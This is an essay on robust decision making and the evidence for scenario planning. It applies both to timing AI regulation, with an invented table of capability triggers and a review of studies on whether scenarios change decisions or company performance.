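Four scenarios can easily miss the conditions in which a policy fails. *Robust decision making*, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses a computer model to test a strategy in hundreds or thousands of futures. Analysts choose a strategy, a measure of success and a range for each uncertain quantity. They run the model with many combinations of values and use statistical software to look for what the failures have in common. They then revise the strategy to cope with those conditions and test it again. Decision-makers consider how likely the remaining failures are only after they know what would cause them.

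An invented example shows the cycle. A government plans to start writing strict rules when AI's time horizon reaches a certain length, and AI becomes dangerous four doublings later. Nobody knows how fast the horizon will double or how long the government will take to act. Combining three possible values for each gives nine futures.

| Time horizons double every | Time from trigger to danger | Rules take 6 months | Rules take 15 months | Rules take 24 months |
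|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | Works | Fails | Fails |
| 5 months | 20 months | Works | Works | Fails |
| 7 months | 28 months | Works | Works | Works |

The strategy fails in three futures, all of which combine fairly fast progress with a slow government. Moving the trigger two doublings earlier gives the government 18, 30 or 42 months, and the strategy then fails only when the fastest progress is combined with the slowest response. If the government also drafted the law in advance, so that it never needed more than 15 months, the strategy would not fail in any of the futures. However, the earlier trigger increases the chance of imposing rules that turn out to be unnecessary.

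In practice the model has many more uncertain quantities, and the pattern of failures is too complicated to see in a table. If the model leaves out a way for AI to become dangerous, none of the thousands of runs will include it, and a strategy that succeeds in all of them may still fail.

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) examined whether scenarios lead people to more robust choices than forecasts do. Participants used a computer tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a very uncertain future. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that performed well across the whole range of uncertainty. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases. The study is useful evidence because it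 compares scenarios with another method. But a robust strategy isn't always better, since protecting against an unlikely disaster can require giving up more than the protection is worth.

### Choosing triggers

RAND's 2026 advice on AGI applies the same idea without the computer model. Sarma and colleagues name events that should prompt a government to reconsider, and they match the type of trigger to the type of policy. Demonstrated AI capabilities should be the main trigger for safety and security measures, while job losses and other labour-market changes can trigger help for workers. This makes sense because a single criminal with a capable model can do harm at once, but unemployment rises only after many companies have adopted the technology. They say spending on innovation should continue whatever people believe about timelines.

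The RAND team also warns that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. One of its suggested triggers, AI completing several-week software projects on its own, illustrates the problem. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete about 50 per cent of the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching two working weeks, or 80 hours, would take fewer than three more doublings, or about eleven months at the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo estimated in April. If a government waited for that trigger and then took two years to pass a law, AI would be much more capable by the time the law came into force.

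The trigger also needs a stated success rate. Without one, it is unclear whether a system that finishes half of its two-week projects has passed the test, and officials who would rather not act could decide that it hasn't.

### Do scenarios change people's judgement?

The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its first AI scenario set to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. This demand suggests that officials find the scenarios useful, but it doesn't show whether they changed any policy or improved it.

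Organisations can produce scenarios without changing their decisions. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Many treated scenario work as a box-ticking exercise, and only some described concrete changes to their investments, business models or risk management. Public reports may leave out confidential decisions, so more companies may have made changes than the reports show. A government department required to use official AI scenarios could likewise add a paragraph about each one and leave its plan unchanged.

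Experiments can separate the effect of scenarios from the enthusiasm of the people who use them. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found, in a study of 252 graduate management students, that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as a loss instead of a gain. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated the quality of their own decisions. People who have worked through an elaborate exercise may feel they decided well even if they didn't.

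Two smaller studies have a similar weakness. In *Effects of scenarios on decision-making quality in early design*, engineers and university students weighed the environmental and financial effects of a new technology, with or without scenarios. Scenarios improved six of the seven decision-making practices measured by a questionnaire, but only slightly. *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility* found no significant change in participants' views of how quickly their organisation could adapt.

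Phadnis and colleagues measured what working experts recommended before and after using scenarios. In a workshop at a US federal transport agency, 27 experts considered 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. For each type, they chose one of four ways of investing, which ranged from committing to specific projects to setting aside money for that type of infrastructure. Before the workshop, 65 per cent of their recommendations were for the least flexible option. After the experts had worked with several scenarios, that share fell to 50 per cent, while support for a more flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

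This is a meaningful shift in professional advice, but without a control group we can't tell how much of it a day of ordinary discussion would have produced. The questionnaire also described how flexible each option was. Flexibility isn't always an advantage, since an agency with a bridge about to fail should commit to repairing it.

Scenarios improved decisions in a laboratory game with a clear right answer. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, had people play several rounds of a business simulation in which they had to abandon an old strategy to succeed. Players who imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and therefore to switch to the winning one. The game rewarded switching, so it can't show whether scenarios would also lead managers to abandon a strategy that still works.

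The exercise helped less when players had been very successful with the old strategy. Similarly, in Phadnis and colleagues' first workshop, experts who studied one scenario changed about 70 per cent of the judgements they had held with some doubt, but only 36 per cent of those they had been most certain of. Some of that certainty may have been justified. But if scenarios have the least effect on confident and successful people, they may do little for the leaders who most need to reconsider.

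Chermack and colleagues also describe a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 a new director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which NASA brought together commercial and international partners. The centre's leaders rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006, partly because many thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. The centre later formed such partnerships and created the post of chief technologist. The account, co-written by someone with more than 30 years at NASA, credits the scenario discussions with starting these changes. The discussions may have contributed, but the growth of commercial spaceflight would have pushed NASA towards partnerships anyway.

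Scenarios can also make decisions worse. In an experiment on production planning, some participants saw only past demand for a product, while others also read best-case and worst-case scenarios. The second group made less accurate forecasts and chose production levels further from the best ones. They seem to have focused on the scenario that matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other. The task was a short-term problem with useful data, where forecasting works well, so the result is weaker evidence about decisions on AI in 2030.

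How an exercise begins also affects the scenarios it produces. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates first received real but one-sided information about the business environment. This information could dramatically change the scenarios they wrote. A facilitator who opened an AI workshop with a list of recent accidents might therefore get different scenarios from one who opened with medical breakthroughs, and any stress test based on those scenarios would differ too.

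Changing one word in the instructions can change people's estimates. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked people for extreme values that were "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". The "probable" and "plausible" groups gave similar answers, although scenario planners have long insisted that the two words mean different things. Those asked for surprising values gave more extreme ones. A team that wants to avoid Shell's mistake of setting its highest oil price too low could therefore ask for surprising outcomes, though the experiment tested only people's estimates, not the decisions they would base on them.

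### Do companies that look ahead earn more?

Company results are more objective evidence than questionnaires, but their causes are harder to identify. In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis published two exploratory studies of scenario planning and company performance. According to Phadnis and colleagues, the research linked scenario planning with faster growth, higher returns on capital and higher profitability. They add that its design can't rule out the reverse explanation, that stronger companies are more likely to use scenario planning. Successful firms have more money for planning departments, and a good manager may both use scenarios and run the rest of the company well.

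Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, tried to address this problem by measuring companies' preparation first and their results seven years later. In 2008 they invited 467 multinational companies in Europe to answer a survey, and 83 gave usable answers. The questions covered how each company looked for signs of change, interpreted them and tried out responses, as well as how complex and changeable its market was. They classed a company as well prepared if its foresight work matched what its market required, and 36 per cent met that standard.

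By 2015 the well-prepared companies averaged 16 per cent profitability, compared with an overall industry average of 12 per cent. They made up 63 per cent of the companies in the most profitable fifth of their industry and 24 per cent of those in the least profitable fifth. Companies that did more foresight work than their market required were 37 per cent less profitable than the well-prepared ones.

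Rohrbeck and Kum also checked whether well-prepared companies had been stronger from the start. In 2008, the most profitable companies were, on average, less prepared than the least profitable, which makes the simplest version of reverse causation unlikely. But companies that do badly in one year tend to move back towards the average later, whatever they do. That could explain some of the improvement among well-prepared companies, though not why they ended up above the average.

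The samples are also small. Profit figures were available for 70 companies and changes in market value for only 42. Forty per cent of the well-prepared companies moved up in their industry's profit ranking and 5 per cent moved down, but that 5 per cent was one company, so the group had only about 20. Rohrbeck and Kum treated any difference above 15 per cent as significant instead of using formal significance tests. In a group of 20, four companies with unusual results are enough to exceed that threshold.

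The study can't isolate the effect of scenarios either. Scenario analysis was one of many practices it counted, alongside technology scouting, work with start-ups and experiments with new products. One healthcare company that moved from the bottom group to the top had a foresight unit and also invested in start-ups. Its success might have come from the investments, which its managers might have chosen without using scenarios.

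### What a fair test would need

*The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 23 distinct ways to create scenarios, few of which researchers have tested for effectiveness. Frith and Tapinos (2020) write that most of the literature asserts that scenario planning works but rarely shows how a particular step leads to a particular result. A European Environment Agency review gathered 52 evaluations from the public and private sectors and still called for more research on how scenarios influence decisions.

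Some management scholars doubt that experiments can help show whether scenarios improve decisions. Henry Mintzberg argued in 1977 that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how real organisations behave. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that organisations are complex but defend experiments, partly by distinguishing two kinds of replication. A direct replication repeats the same procedure, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea in a different setting. If scenarios encouraged flexible choices among students, transport planners and health officials alike, it would be hard to dismiss the result as a product of one artificial task.

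Governments could run such a test on AI policy by asking several dozen teams of officials to draft a plan for the same problem, such as protecting hospitals from AI-enabled cyberattacks, and randomly assigning each team a method. Some would use a scenario set, some a forecast with its reasoning, and the rest would spend the same time criticising one another's drafts. Outside experts who didn't know which method each team had used would then judge how the plans would perform in futures that no team had seen. The futures should be new to the teams because a team could otherwise score well just by preparing for the scenarios it had been given.
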